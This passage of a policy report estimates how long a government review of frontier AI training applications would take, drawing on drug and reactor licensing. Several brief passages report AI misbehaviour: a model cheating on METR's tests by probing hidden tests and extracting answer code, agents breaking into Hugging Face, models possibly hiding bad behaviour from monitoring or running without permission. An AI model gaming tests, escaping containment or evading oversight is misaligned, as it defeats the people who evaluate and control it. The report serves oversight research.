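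The economist Sam Peltzman made a broader case in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used earlier trends to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the 1962 law, and compared this with the actual number, which had dropped from about 40 a year to about 16. He blamed the law for nearly all of the drop and found little evidence that it had spared consumers many useless drugs. He estimated that their net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases.

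Drug research also became less productive outside the United States. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), found that the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, which had lighter rules. By those figures, the law accounts for part of the American decline, and something common to both countries accounts for the rest.

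The value of an unavailable drug is also easy to overestimate. Wardell suggested that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Other drugs of the same type proved safe and did save many lives, as Wardell had expected practolol to do.

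Peltzman's estimate also mainly reflects the effects of testing. The 1962 law required companies to prove that drugs worked, which made trials longer and more expensive, and some drugs were no longer worth developing. A faster review after the trials would have recovered only a small part of that loss. Carpenter and Ezell likewise say that the main burden of approval systems comes from the experiments done before the agency's decision.

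*Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt, Gottschalk and Sun, 2008) gives the best-known estimate for faster review alone. It estimates that companies and patients gained $14 billion to $31 billion because drugs arrived sooner under the user fee laws, which it converts into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. It puts the extreme upper limit of the harm from drugs that the FDA later withdrew on safety grounds at 56,000 years of life.

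Even the lowest estimate of the benefit is more than twice the highest estimate of the harm. However, Philipson and colleagues inferred the benefit from what people spent on the drugs, valuing a year of life at $100,000, rather than counting patients who lived longer. The accuracy of their figure therefore depends on how well sales measure health. The result also doesn't show that fees were necessary, since tax-funded reviewers might have achieved the same speed.

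By then the lag had largely reversed. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration* reports that the share of new drugs introduced first in the United States rose from 2 or 3 percent in the 1980s to 60 percent in 1998. Faster approval was probably one of several causes, since the United States was also the most profitable market. The episode supports the critics on one point, that much of the waiting in the 1980s was not essential, because the FDA later did without it.

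### Where AI doesn't fit the drug model

The drug-lag debate was possible because both sides knew which drugs existed abroad and roughly what those drugs did. Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval depends on several such conditions, and that frontier AI does not yet meet them.

One difference between drugs and AI models is that a drug stays the same. The FDA can pool results from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule that pharmacies will sell. Developers and their customers keep altering AI models by training them further or connecting them to new tools. Either can change how dangerous a model is, so evidence about one version may be of little use in judging the next.

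Drug reviewers also have a better idea of what to look for. They check a new drug for liver damage because many drugs cause it, and they have standard ways to measure it and estimate how often it will occur. AI testers have no comparable list of known harms. They can try to provoke dangerous behaviour, but they mostly test for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that US regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better in tests than in use.

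The FDA also gets a lot of help from other institutions. Hospitals and research funders make it hard to run a secret trial, and insurers generally won't pay for an unapproved drug. AI has few such institutions. Officials might be able to detect the huge data centres that frontier training needs, but that would show only that a run was happening, not whether the developer had tested the model honestly. Carpenter and Ezell see enforcement and the lack of well-defined risks as the biggest obstacles, and add that a regime in one country could drive activity to places with weaker rules.

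Carpenter and Ezell don't regard any of this as permanent. Under the first national drug law, passed in 1906, officials could act against a bad medicine only after it was on sale. Review before sale came in 1938 and compulsory approval in 1962, and the testing system took decades to develop. They suggest that lighter rules for AI, such as reporting requirements, could produce some of the knowledge a later approval system would need.

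Until that knowledge exists, the 10 months of a standard drug review are a weak precedent for a training licence. The FDA uses that time to review a huge file of trial results, using methods that both the agency and the drug company accept. Reviewers of a training run would have much less to read and far less agreement on how to read it. More time would help them check the data centre's security or repeat a calculation, but it would not help much with a danger that nobody knows how to test for.

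## What do nuclear reactor review times show?

Nuclear regulators often have to judge a reactor before it is built, so reactor licensing is a closer precedent for licensing AI training than drug approval is. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a company can build and run a commercial reactor. Its reviews have usually taken years, though the latest ones were faster.

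### The stages of a reactor licence

The NRC can give several kinds of permission:

- A construction permit lets a company build a plant at a named site, on the basis of a preliminary design.
- An operating licence lets it run the finished plant. The company applies for this later, with the final design.
- A combined licence covers both building and running. The company needs a nearly complete design at the start, and after construction the NRC mainly checks that the plant matches it.
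- A design certification approves a standard design without a site. Companies can then cite it in their own applications, and the NRC doesn't reopen the questions it has settled.

The construction permit is the closest match to permission to start training, because reviewers have to decide before the final evidence exists. A combined licence would be a poor model because it would require the developer to describe the finished AI system before training it, which nobody can yet do reliably.

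A regulator can permit construction of a reactor while leaving some safety questions for later. The NRC recently did this for TerraPower, which wants to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. In the NRC's *Memorandum and Order*, the commissioners authorised construction but noted that they were not approving the design. One of the biggest uncertainties was whether the liquid sodium that carries heat from the reactor could react with the molten salt that stores it. TerraPower still has research to do on this, so the staff proposed a permit condition requiring annual progress reports. The NRC's independent safety advisers also listed sodium fires, earthquake resistance and the passive cooling system as needing close examination before the plant operates.

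Leaving these questions open is fairly safe because a reactor under construction isn't running, and the NRC can still refuse to let it operate. Postponing questions would be riskier when licensing AI training, since a partly trained model may already be worth stealing. Reviewers of a training licence would have about as much evidence as the NRC has at the construction stage, but they could postpone fewer of the hard questions.

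### Four reviews

| Project | Permission | Accepted for review | Decision | Days | Schedule for the staff's safety review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4 | Combined licences | 30 May 2008 | 10 February 2012 | 1,351 | — |
| NuScale | Staff's safety approval of a design | 23 March 2017 | 28 August 2020 | 1,254 | 42 months planned, and met |
| Hermes | Construction permit | 29 November 2021 | 14 December 2023 | 745 | 21 months planned, 18 taken |
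| Kemmerer | Construction permit | 21 May 2024 | 9 March 2026 | 657 | 27 months planned, about 18 taken |

The day counts leave out a lot of earlier work. TerraPower waited another 54 days for the NRC to accept its application, and before that it spent years discussing the design with NRC staff. According to World Nuclear News' *US regulators conclude Hermes safety review*, Kairos Power, the developer of the small Hermes test reactor in Tennessee, began such talks in 2018, three years before it applied.

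The NuScale figure also leaves out the time the NRC took to write the federal regulation required to certify the design. The agency's staff had finished evaluating the small reactor's safety on schedule. The Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design* (2020) gave August 2021 as the expected date for the regulation, but it came out in January 2023, nearly six years after the NRC had accepted the application.

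The most useful published figures for the amount of review work come from Kemmerer. The NRC's *Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1 Construction Permit Application Review Schedule* (2024) estimated that the review would take 27,000 staff hours, or about 15 people working for a year, and $4 million of contractors' help, not counting the hearing. The safety review finished 11 percent under budget, according to the Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower's Natrium Advanced Reactor*.

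Spread over the planned 27 months, 27,000 hours of work would occupy only six or seven full-time staff at once, so the amount of work doesn't explain the length of the schedule. The schedule was long partly because it included time for sign-off. The NRC planned to have an advanced draft of its safety evaluation by November 2025 and the final version in August 2026, with the nine months between set aside for managers, lawyers and the safety advisers to review what the technical staff had written.

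In July 2025 the NRC moved the completion date up to the end of that year. NRC's *Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1 Construction Permit Application Review Status* (2025) attributes the change mainly to shorter reviews by managers and the advisory committee. TerraPower's *NRC Approves the Natrium® Reactor Construction Permit* also credits the company's complete application and quick answers. Both probably helped, although each organisation has a reason to praise its own contribution.

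### Why the reviews took so long

New designs take longer because the existing rules and methods don't quite fit them. The NRC wrote many of its rules for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so reviewers of a sodium-cooled plant have to work out which ones apply. The owner of the Vogtle plant in Georgia had a related problem because it applied to build two Westinghouse AP1000 reactors while the NRC was still reviewing changes to their design. The agency certified the amended design on 30 December 2011 and issued the Vogtle licences six weeks later.

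The NRC can review a second application for a familiar design much faster. Kairos applied in July 2023 to build Hermes 2, a plant with two reactors similar to the first Hermes. GAIN's *NRC Issues Safety Evaluation Supporting the Construction Permit Application* reports that the NRC finished its safety review in 12 months, four months ahead of schedule. An NRC official told POWER Magazine that the review used about 60 percent fewer resources than expected because the staff could draw on their work for Hermes.

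AI reviewers would get some of this benefit, because a developer's next training plan will usually share much of its method and security with the last one. But developers train each new frontier model to do things the previous one couldn't, and familiarity would help less in assessing those new abilities, which are the main reason for the review.

An incomplete application and later design changes caused much of the trouble in NuScale's review. NRC staff recall in *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) that when the company applied, it had not finished designing the piping and was still testing a new type of valve for the emergency cooling system. The tests led to design changes during the review, so both the company and the staff had to redo analyses. The staff tracked 29 especially difficult issues, some of them due to missing information.

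NuScale also took longer to answer questions than the NRC wanted. The agency proposed a 30-day limit for each answer, and the company asked for 60. NuScale met the 60-day limit about 70 percent of the time, and many of the late answers concerned the hardest problems. For Kemmerer, TerraPower agreed to 30 days for a first round of questions and 45 for a second.

These causes would very likely recur with AI, probably in a worse form. A developer couldn't submit a complete application until it had finished its small trial runs. If it applied earlier, it would keep finding improvements while the reviewers were still reading the old plan. Asking for a complete application, the obvious lesson from NuScale, would move some of the delay from after the filing date to before it.

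Hearings are more a matter of legal choice. The Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing on every construction permit, even if nobody objects. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) explains that the NRC's commissioners held these hearings without public participation, to check the staff's work. For Kemmerer, they sent nine written questions to the staff and the company. The final stage, from when the staff stated its case to when the permit was issued, took 81 days.

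When members of the public object, the process can take much longer. Five non-profit groups challenged the Vogtle application in 2008, and disputes continued throughout the review. Nobody asked to intervene in the Kemmerer review, so its length of 657 days shows how fast the NRC can act without opposition.

Congress could leave public hearings out of an AI licensing law, and developers would press it to do so because training plans contain trade secrets. Lawsuits would be harder to avoid, since a developer that was denied a license could sue, and so might a group that thought the regulator had approved something dangerous.

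Staffing matters in reactor review as it does in drug review, and an AI office would have the same problem. Part of the NRC's difficulty was management. The agency gave NuScale no estimate of the hours the review would need and had no good way to compare hours spent with progress made. Divisions reviewed separate chapters of the application without always knowing how much their chapter mattered to the reactor's overall safety. The staff concluded that a smaller team with a mix of specialists should start work before the application arrives, and they used such a core team for Kemmerer. An AI office could do the same from its first application, at little cost.

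### The push for speed

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to encourage new types of reactor. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) lists lower licensing fees and prizes for developers among the act's measures. The act also required the NRC to speed up its hearings.

President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to decide on reactor licences within 18 months (NBC Los Angeles, *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*). All four reviews in the table took longer than that from acceptance to decision. Kemmerer came closest, exceeding the limit by about three and a half months. The order didn't formally cover Kemmerer's application, but the NRC cited it when setting an earlier completion date for the review.

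The order also required the agency to rewrite its rules, and in 2026 the changes came quickly:

- In March the NRC finished a licensing framework, Part 53, for reactors of any type.
- In May a rule took effect that settles common environmental questions in advance. National Law Review's *NRC's Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026) counts 119 issues, of which a qualifying applicant can rely on a general finding for 100.
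- In July the agency proposed a further overhaul of reactor licensing, which runs to 553 pages according to Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.
- In October it set time limits of 18, 12 or 6 months for contested hearings, depending on how complex the case is.
- In November it narrowed the work of its independent safety advisers to what the law requires and to issues that are "novel or noteworthy".

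The hearing rule may save more time by starting hearings earlier than by limiting their length. Hearings used to wait until the staff had finished their technical review. Under the new rule, they start during the review, soon after a judge accepts an objection. The NRC's general counsel predicted that the hearing would always end by the time the staff finished, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). The rule applies to cases announced from 3 December 2026, so no results exist yet.

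A developer can now also build a first reactor without an NRC licence. Another of the May 2025 orders lets the Departments of Energy and Defense authorise reactors on federal land under their own powers. A developer that wants to sell the design commercially still needs the NRC's approval, but under a rule finished in October 2026, it can support its application with analyses and test results from the government project. According to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*, the developer must also identify any differences between the government-authorised reactor and the proposed commercial plant, such as changes to the design or hazards at the new site.

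In the AI equivalent, a developer might do a first large training run under a defence agency's supervision and then show the results to a civilian regulator. The regulator would have real evidence instead of forecasts, but the riskiest run, the first of its kind, would take place without its permission.

### Has speed cost independence?

Most of the criticism concerns who checks the work and whether enough experienced reviewers remain. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* summarises the objections to the October rule on government test data. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that some of the data would be classified and that the public would lose independent civilian oversight. They also pointed out that government projects may not accept the same levels of risk as commercial ones.

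The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently and hold applicants to the same requirements as before, and it added wording to the rule to make this clear. Supporters, including the Heritage Foundation and two reactor developers, described the traditional route as slow and expensive. Joe Dominguez, who runs the power company Constellation, had complained in 2025 that the industry was "answering silly questions, not the important ones".

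The criticism about staff losses is harder for the agency to answer because one of its own commissioners made it. Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the NRC was losing its most senior people and would replace them with "interns and fellows". The White House budget plan for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. Even if a rule keeps the safety standard the same, applying that standard to an unfamiliar reactor takes people who can tell which of the applicant's calculations to distrust.

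The Kemmerer review gives both sides some support. NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025) explains that the technical staff chose which chapters the agency's lawyers would look at, and that some chapters got no legal review. The advisory committee held its first meeting on the application on 8 October 2025 and sent its conclusions on 16 November. This meant less checking, but the committee still examined the new features and supported the permit, and the NRC will review the final design before the reactor runs.

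Nobody can yet tell whether the faster review missed anything important. TerraPower expects to finish building its reactor in February 2031, and a mistake might not show up until well after that. Since a training run lasts months, an AI regulator might learn sooner whether its reviews were good enough, but it would also have less time to correct a mistake.

### What sharing the work could save

Countries could reduce duplication by relying on each other's reviews, but reactor licensing offers only modest evidence that this would work. Britain's counterpart to design certification is the Generic Design Assessment, in which the nuclear and environmental regulators examine a design before anyone gets permission to build it. Hitachi-GE's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor took more than four years to go through this process, from 2013 to December 2017, even though the United States had certified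 the design in 1997, according to a Department of Energy summary, and Japan had been running reactors of this type since 1996.

The American and Canadian nuclear regulators agreed in 2019 to cooperate on advanced reactors. In 2022 they completed a joint review of one part of the safety case for Terrestrial Energy's molten-salt reactor, the company's method for listing the events that could start an accident. Each regulator still makes its own licensing decision, so the joint work saves effort only on the topics that both examine.

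The Hermes 2 review suggests a rough upper limit for such savings, because two countries could hardly share more work than one agency can reuse when it reviews similar reactors from the same company. The NRC saved far more effort than time, and its review was only a quarter shorter than planned. Two countries that shared reviews of AI training plans might likewise save much scarce expert time but shorten the developer's wait by far less. They would also have to agree on who could see the developer's secrets.

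### How long the plan stays the same

A long review makes more sense for a reactor than for a training run because a reactor lasts much longer. TerraPower expects to apply for a 40-year operating licence, and the 657-day wait is less than 5 percent of that. The wait was also a fairly small part of the project. The Department of Energy chose the design for support in October 2020, and the company's current schedule has construction ending more than ten years later.

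A wait of 657 days would be more than 13 times the median lead for a frontier model in Epoch AI's count. By then, the developer would no longer want to train the model it had described. Each revision during the review would also give the reviewers more to check, so frequent changes to the plan would tend to lengthen the review further.

The Kemmerer permit offers a partial solution. NRC staff and the company agreed that design changes during construction might require an amendment if they significantly altered the plant's main safety criteria or lowered the safety classification of its equipment. Other changes go through the company's own controls, and the NRC follows them through reports and inspections. A training licence could similarly fix the security measures, the computation limit and the test results that would stop the run, while letting the developer change the data or the architecture.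 It would be hard to decide which changes affect safety, because an AI developer may not find out until the model is trained, whereas reactor engineers have decades of experience to draw on.

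## How long would a meaningful review of a training application take?

A meaningful review would take roughly six to nine weeks for a developer that has applied before, 12 to 19 weeks for a new applicant, and 18 to 34 weeks for a new kind of training run. These totals come from adding up the time needed for the tasks involved, most of which resemble work that regulators or AI evaluators already do. Understaffing could easily double them, because applications would wait in a queue before anyone read them.

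### The work in a review

A reviewer would have six main tasks:

1. Check that the application is complete.
2. Test the forecast of what the model will be able to do.
3. Inspect the security of the data centres and of the systems that contain the model during training.
4. Judge the safety argument, which is the developer's case that its precautions are strong enough for the abilities it expects.
5. Send questions to the developer and study the answers.
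6. Decide, and set out the reasons and conditions.

Drug and reactor regulators take about two months to check that an application is complete. A training application would be much shorter than the ones they receive, so two or three weeks might be enough for a new applicant. One week might be enough for a developer that had applied before and knew what the office required.

The forecast is the hardest part to check. Under *Certified Safe*, the developer would support its predictions with scaling laws, formulas fitted to small training runs to predict how well a larger run will do. Reviewers would have to refit those formulas, look for trial runs that the developer left out, and work out what a predicted test score implies about dangerous abilities. The last step is the weakest, and Salvador concedes that the method may miss abilities that appear suddenly. The closest documented task is advising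 on the design of an important drug trial, which takes the FDA up to 45 days.

The security inspection would have to check the protection against outside thieves and each layer that contains the models themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such layers. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt its research systems so that frontier models train without live internet access. It restricts what each model can do, runs the work on isolated virtual machines, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models then try to break out. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes an exercise in which an outside tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic probing its safeguards. Three weeks is therefore a reasonable minimum for a company that inspectors have never visited.

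The best precedent for judging a safety argument is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start running on a small scale without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not yet make such an operation hard to shut down.

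This exercise is closer to a training review than most AI evaluations, because METR assessed each company's precautions as a whole rather than one finished model. The assessment window ran for four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March. METR's *Featured Research* dates the report 19 May, 92 days after the window opened. Some of that time went on writing private reports to the companies and agreeing what METR could publish, work that a confidential review could partly avoid. But METR covered only one kind of risk, and any company could have withdrawn without explanation. A regulator with the power to refuse an application would have to look at more risks and test the companies' claims more rigorously.

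The time spent on questions depends mostly on how quickly the applicant answers. An AI developer with expensive chips waiting to be used would probably answer faster than TerraPower, which had 30 to 45 days to respond to each round of questions, though some questions would require a new experiment.

A decision can take days or months. S. 5616 would give officials five days to announce a result, while the last stage of the Kemmerer review, which included a compulsory hearing, took 81 days. An AI office without compulsory hearings could probably finish an ordinary case in a week or two.

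### What can happen at the same time

The security inspection can start on the first day and overlap with almost everything else. The safety argument has to wait, at least in part, for the forecast, because in *Certified Safe* the abilities the developer predicts determine which precautions it needs. If reviewers conclude the model will probably be better at hacking than the developer expects, the developer may have to strengthen its containment, and the reviewers must then judge the new version.

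A higher forecast could also bring the inspectors back for a second visit. *Certified Safe* would require every safety measure to be in place by the start of training, so nobody could fully inspect a data centre still under construction. In that case the start date would depend on when construction finished, and the review would add little delay.

### How long evaluators have had with recent models

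Outside evaluators have had between three working days and about four weeks with most recent models before release. These evaluators include the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing periods that developers and evaluators have made public. An AI model did much of the compiling and miclchen spot-checked it, but the entries quote the original reports.

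| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, with first access four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | First access seven days before release |
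| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

These periods are poor evidence of how much time a good evaluation needs, since developers set them to fit their launch schedules. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had access to Claude Opus 4.6 for less than two weeks. It decided against a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted to run would have taken a long time to develop. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most kinds of serious risk and most evaluation methods. GPT-5 is the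 only model in the table that reached an evaluator that far ahead of launch, and METR actively worked on it for less than 20 business days.

The list may not be typical, since many developers never disclose how long testers had, but it shows no sign that testers got more time as the models became more capable.

A very short test can still be useful when the evaluator has everything ready. AISI completed one set of runs in four days, from 25 to 28 July 2026, and reported on them on 4 and 5 August. Even in this case, the reporting took about a week, longer than the runs themselves.

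### Which tests have to wait for the model

The periods in the table and AISI's July runs all concern models that already existed, so a regulator could not ask for such results before granting a training licence.

Trials with human volunteers are the slowest kind of evaluation. Researchers ran a randomised trial with 153 participants from June to August 2025 to measure how much AI models help novices with laboratory biology, and published it in February 2026. This took about eight months from start to publication, and by then several developers had released successors to the mid-2025 models used in the trial. A trial like this is too slow for a pre-release review, let alone one before training, but reviewers of the next model can use its results to judge how dangerous the last one was.

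Reviewers of a training plan would rely heavily on evidence of this kind about earlier models. METR has already used such evidence in a similar way. When it evaluated GPT-5, METR also considered whether further development of similar models could become dangerous, and found that incremental development was unlikely to create certain risks. It wrote that developers should ideally do this kind of evaluation before or during training, adapted to their plans. Because of its earlier finding, when METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later, it mainly had to check that the new model was an incremental change. It found no important change in the model's design, in what the model could access, or in the incentives that training gave it.

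A training reviewer could ask the same question about a plan, and the answer may come quickly for a modest extension of an existing model. The question is less useful for a run meant to produce abilities that earlier models lacked, and a licence matters most for such runs.

### Why tests of long tasks take longer

One of METR's main measures is the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR measures length by timing skilled people on a range of software tasks. Finding a model's time horizon requires some tasks that the model usually fails, so as models improve, evaluators need longer tasks and must first time people doing them.

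If an evaluator wants 20 new tasks that each take a skilled person a 40-hour week, and has three people attempt each one, the attempts take 2,400 hours. That is more than a year of work for one full-time employee before any AI model is tested. With longer tasks, the models' attempts also get longer, as do the records that staff must read to find out whether a model solved the task or cheated.

Cheating largely spoiled METR's measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In some attempts, the model exploited its own submissions to find out about hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) obtained three very different results, depending on how it treated these attempts:

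- about 11 hours if they counted as failures;
- about 71 hours if METR discarded them, with a plausible range from 13 hours to 11,400;
- more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

METR didn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond others on software and research tasks, but it based this on scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities. Another month with the same tests would probably not have helped much, because the evaluators needed better tasks. A regulator with staff to spare can write better tasks between applications, so writing them need not delay any particular developer.

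### What automation can save

Automated tests save the most time when they already exist. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could have both harmless and harmful uses. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI, developed it with CAISI, which the government has since renamed CAISSI. Scale has tested roughly 30 models with it, and testing another should take little effort.

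The test took much longer to produce. Scale and CAISI announced their partnership in February 2025, and DualChem, its first result, appeared in October 2026. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions have to stay secret because models can learn the answers to widely circulated tests. A licensing office would therefore need a steady supply of new questions.

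People also have to interpret the scores. Scale found that models often recognised a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. Whether that matters depends on how much the answer would help a novice and whether the developer plans to add a filter, and reviewers can't determine either from an automatic score.

For a training licence, automated tests would be most useful for checking the forecast. Reviewers could run the same questions on the developer's small trial models and its previous frontier model, and see whether the results follow the predicted curve. That might cut a few days or a week from the forecast stage. It would not shorten the data centre inspection, and would barely shorten a dispute over whether the safety argument makes sense.

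Some questions can't be answered by testing a model before release. METR warns that if future models show less bad behaviour, they may have learned to hide it from the developer's monitoring. Ruling that out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI has begun to allow more of this access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will carry out two assessments of alignment and monitoring that focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and researchers from Goodfire will analyse models during training.

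This work happens during training, so it need not delay the start. A licence could require the work as a condition and defer some questions until later, which would shorten the initial review. Questions about theft and escape would still belong in the initial review.

### Adding up the critical path

The figures below are rough estimates in weeks, based on comparison with the work described above. A "new kind of run" is one where past results are a poor guide, for example because the developer has changed the model's basic design or wants to apply reinforcement learning on a far larger scale.

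| Task | Closest documented work | Repeat applicant | New applicant | New kind of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | 54 to 60 days for reactors and drugs | 1 | 2–3 | 2–4 |
| Capability forecast | 45 days for advice on a drug trial; two to three weeks for METR's larger evaluations | 2–3 | 4–6 | 6–10 |
| Security inspection, in parallel | Three weeks inside Anthropic | 1–2 | 3–6 | 3–6 |
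| Safety argument | Four-week assessment by METR, 92 days to publication | 1–2 | 3–4 | 4–8 |
| Questions and answers | 30 days, then 45, for a reactor | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–8 |
| Decision | 5 days in S. 5616; 81 days for a reactor | 1 | 1–2 | 2–4 |
| **Total on the critical path** | | **6–9** | **12–19** | **18–34** |

The totals leave out the security inspection because it should finish while other reviewers are still working on the forecast and safety argument. If the office did every task in turn, the totals would rise to 7–11, 15–25 and 21–40 weeks. The upper ends are somewhat pessimistic, since they assume every stage goes badly in the same review.

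The estimate for repeat applicants assumes that most of the security and safety file carries over from the last application, which may be too optimistic. METR took three weeks to review GPT-5 and two to review GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the NRC's staff took 18 months to review the first Hermes reactor project and 12 to review the second. In both cases, familiarity saved about a third of the time. If it saved only a third for training applications, a repeat applicant would wait 8 to 13 weeks instead of 6 to 9.

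A new applicant's review takes longer mainly because reviewers can't check its forecasts against a track record. An established developer can show that its forecasts for its last three models were accurate. A newcomer's curves may be just as good, but reviewers would have to check more of the underlying runs to find out.

The estimate for a new kind of run is the least reliable of the three. Reviewers might ask the developer for extra trial runs of intermediate size, which take time. They might also have to invent a test, which Apollo thought would take too long for Claude Opus 4.6. *Certified Safe* would allow wider tolerance ranges for novel models and narrow them during training, which could shorten the wait considerably. But a regulator that accepts a very wide range has not learned much about what the model will do.

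Ten people working full time for nine weeks would put in 3,600 hours, about 13 percent of the 27,000 that the NRC planned for its review of the Kemmerer reactor. A training plan has far fewer physical parts to check, but the difference is large enough that the AI estimate could well be too low.

The figures also depend on reviewers knowing what would count as a good answer. Khan, discussing OpenAI's proposed federal law, points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development.

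### When applications queue

The review times above start when a team is ready to read the application. If the team is busy, the developer waits longer, and the wait grows very fast as the office nears full capacity.

A standard result from queueing theory shows why. Suppose one team can finish μ applications a year and receives λ applications a year, at random times. If it takes them in order and the length of a review varies a lot, the average time from filing to decision is 1/(μ − λ) years. With a capacity of 12 reviews a year, the result is:

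| Applications a year | Share of the team's time in use | Average time from filing to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 2 months |
| 10 | 83% | 6 months |
| 11 | 92% | 12 months |

In each row the review itself takes one month on average, and the rest is waiting. Going from 10 applications to 11 adds six months of waiting but only one month of work. At 12 or more, the formula no longer applies because the backlog keeps growing.

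The waits arise because a team can't use idle time in one month to review applications that arrive in the next. If nobody applies in March and three developers apply in April, two of them have to wait. An office that looks efficient because its staff are always busy will therefore review applications slowly.

If every review took exactly one month, the average time to a decision at 10 applications a year would fall from six months to three and a half. Sharing a queue between two teams would help about as much, even if review times still varied. If the teams took 20 applications a year from one list instead of 10 each from separate lists, the average would fall from six months to a little over three. But developers watch each other and may well apply at the same time, which would make the waits longer than the formula gives.

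A capacity of 12 applications a year is optimistic for a single team. At the pace estimated above, a team that took one repeat application at a time would finish six to nine a year. To reach 12, its security inspectors and forecasters would have to start on the next application as soon as they finished their part of the current one. At that capacity, with 10 applications a year, the developer would wait about five months in the queue before a review of six to nine weeks.

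### Who would do the reviews

The United States has far too few staff for this. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It has lost employees and has no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months.

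If each employee costs $250,000 a year and the office buys no computing, $10 million pays for 40 people. Working 1,800 hours a year each, they could complete about 20 repeat reviews of 3,600 hours if they did nothing else. But the office also develops standards and tests finished models. If that work took half the staff's time, 10 repeat reviews a year would use up the rest, and even a few applications from newcomers would create a backlog.

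METR's output suggests this may be a generous estimate. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine published evaluation reports for 2025, six of them in cooperation with the developer. For 2026 it lists only two by late September, though METR also did larger projects that year, including its review of the four companies and an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. These reports cover fewer risks than a licensing decision would, and METR has no duty to evaluate everyone who asks.

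*Certified Safe* notes that the part of the Federal Aviation Administration that certifies aircraft employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts. An AI office would have far fewer license applicants and need far fewer staff, but even a small team would be hard to recruit because only about 5 percent of people with AI doctorates work in government.

The number of applications would depend on the threshold and on whether one licence covers a whole training programme. If each of the five or so frontier developers applied twice a year, the office would receive 10 applications, and one from a sixth company would make 11. With one team and an annual capacity of 12, that extra application would double the average wait to a year.

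The number of applications would probably rise over time under a fixed threshold. *Certified Safe* puts the growth of training computation at more than four times a year. At that rate, a developer whose largest run today uses a tenth of the threshold would need a licence in less than 20 months. The same developer would reach a threshold of 10^25 FLOP almost 20 months before it reached one of 10^26. Growth may have changed since Salvador wrote in 2024, but a regulator that hired only enough staff for its first year's applications would run a considerable risk of having too few in later years.

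Outside experts could add review capacity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that government-sponsored research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the standards that the government uses to classify frontier models. It describes the added time and expense of an extra assessor as manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. The same centres could examine training applications. The extra handover might add a week to each review, but that would be worthwhile for an office with a five-month queue.

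### When several governments decide

An international regime would add time even if every country had enough reviewers. How much it adds depends mostly on whether the countries review an application at the same time or one after another.

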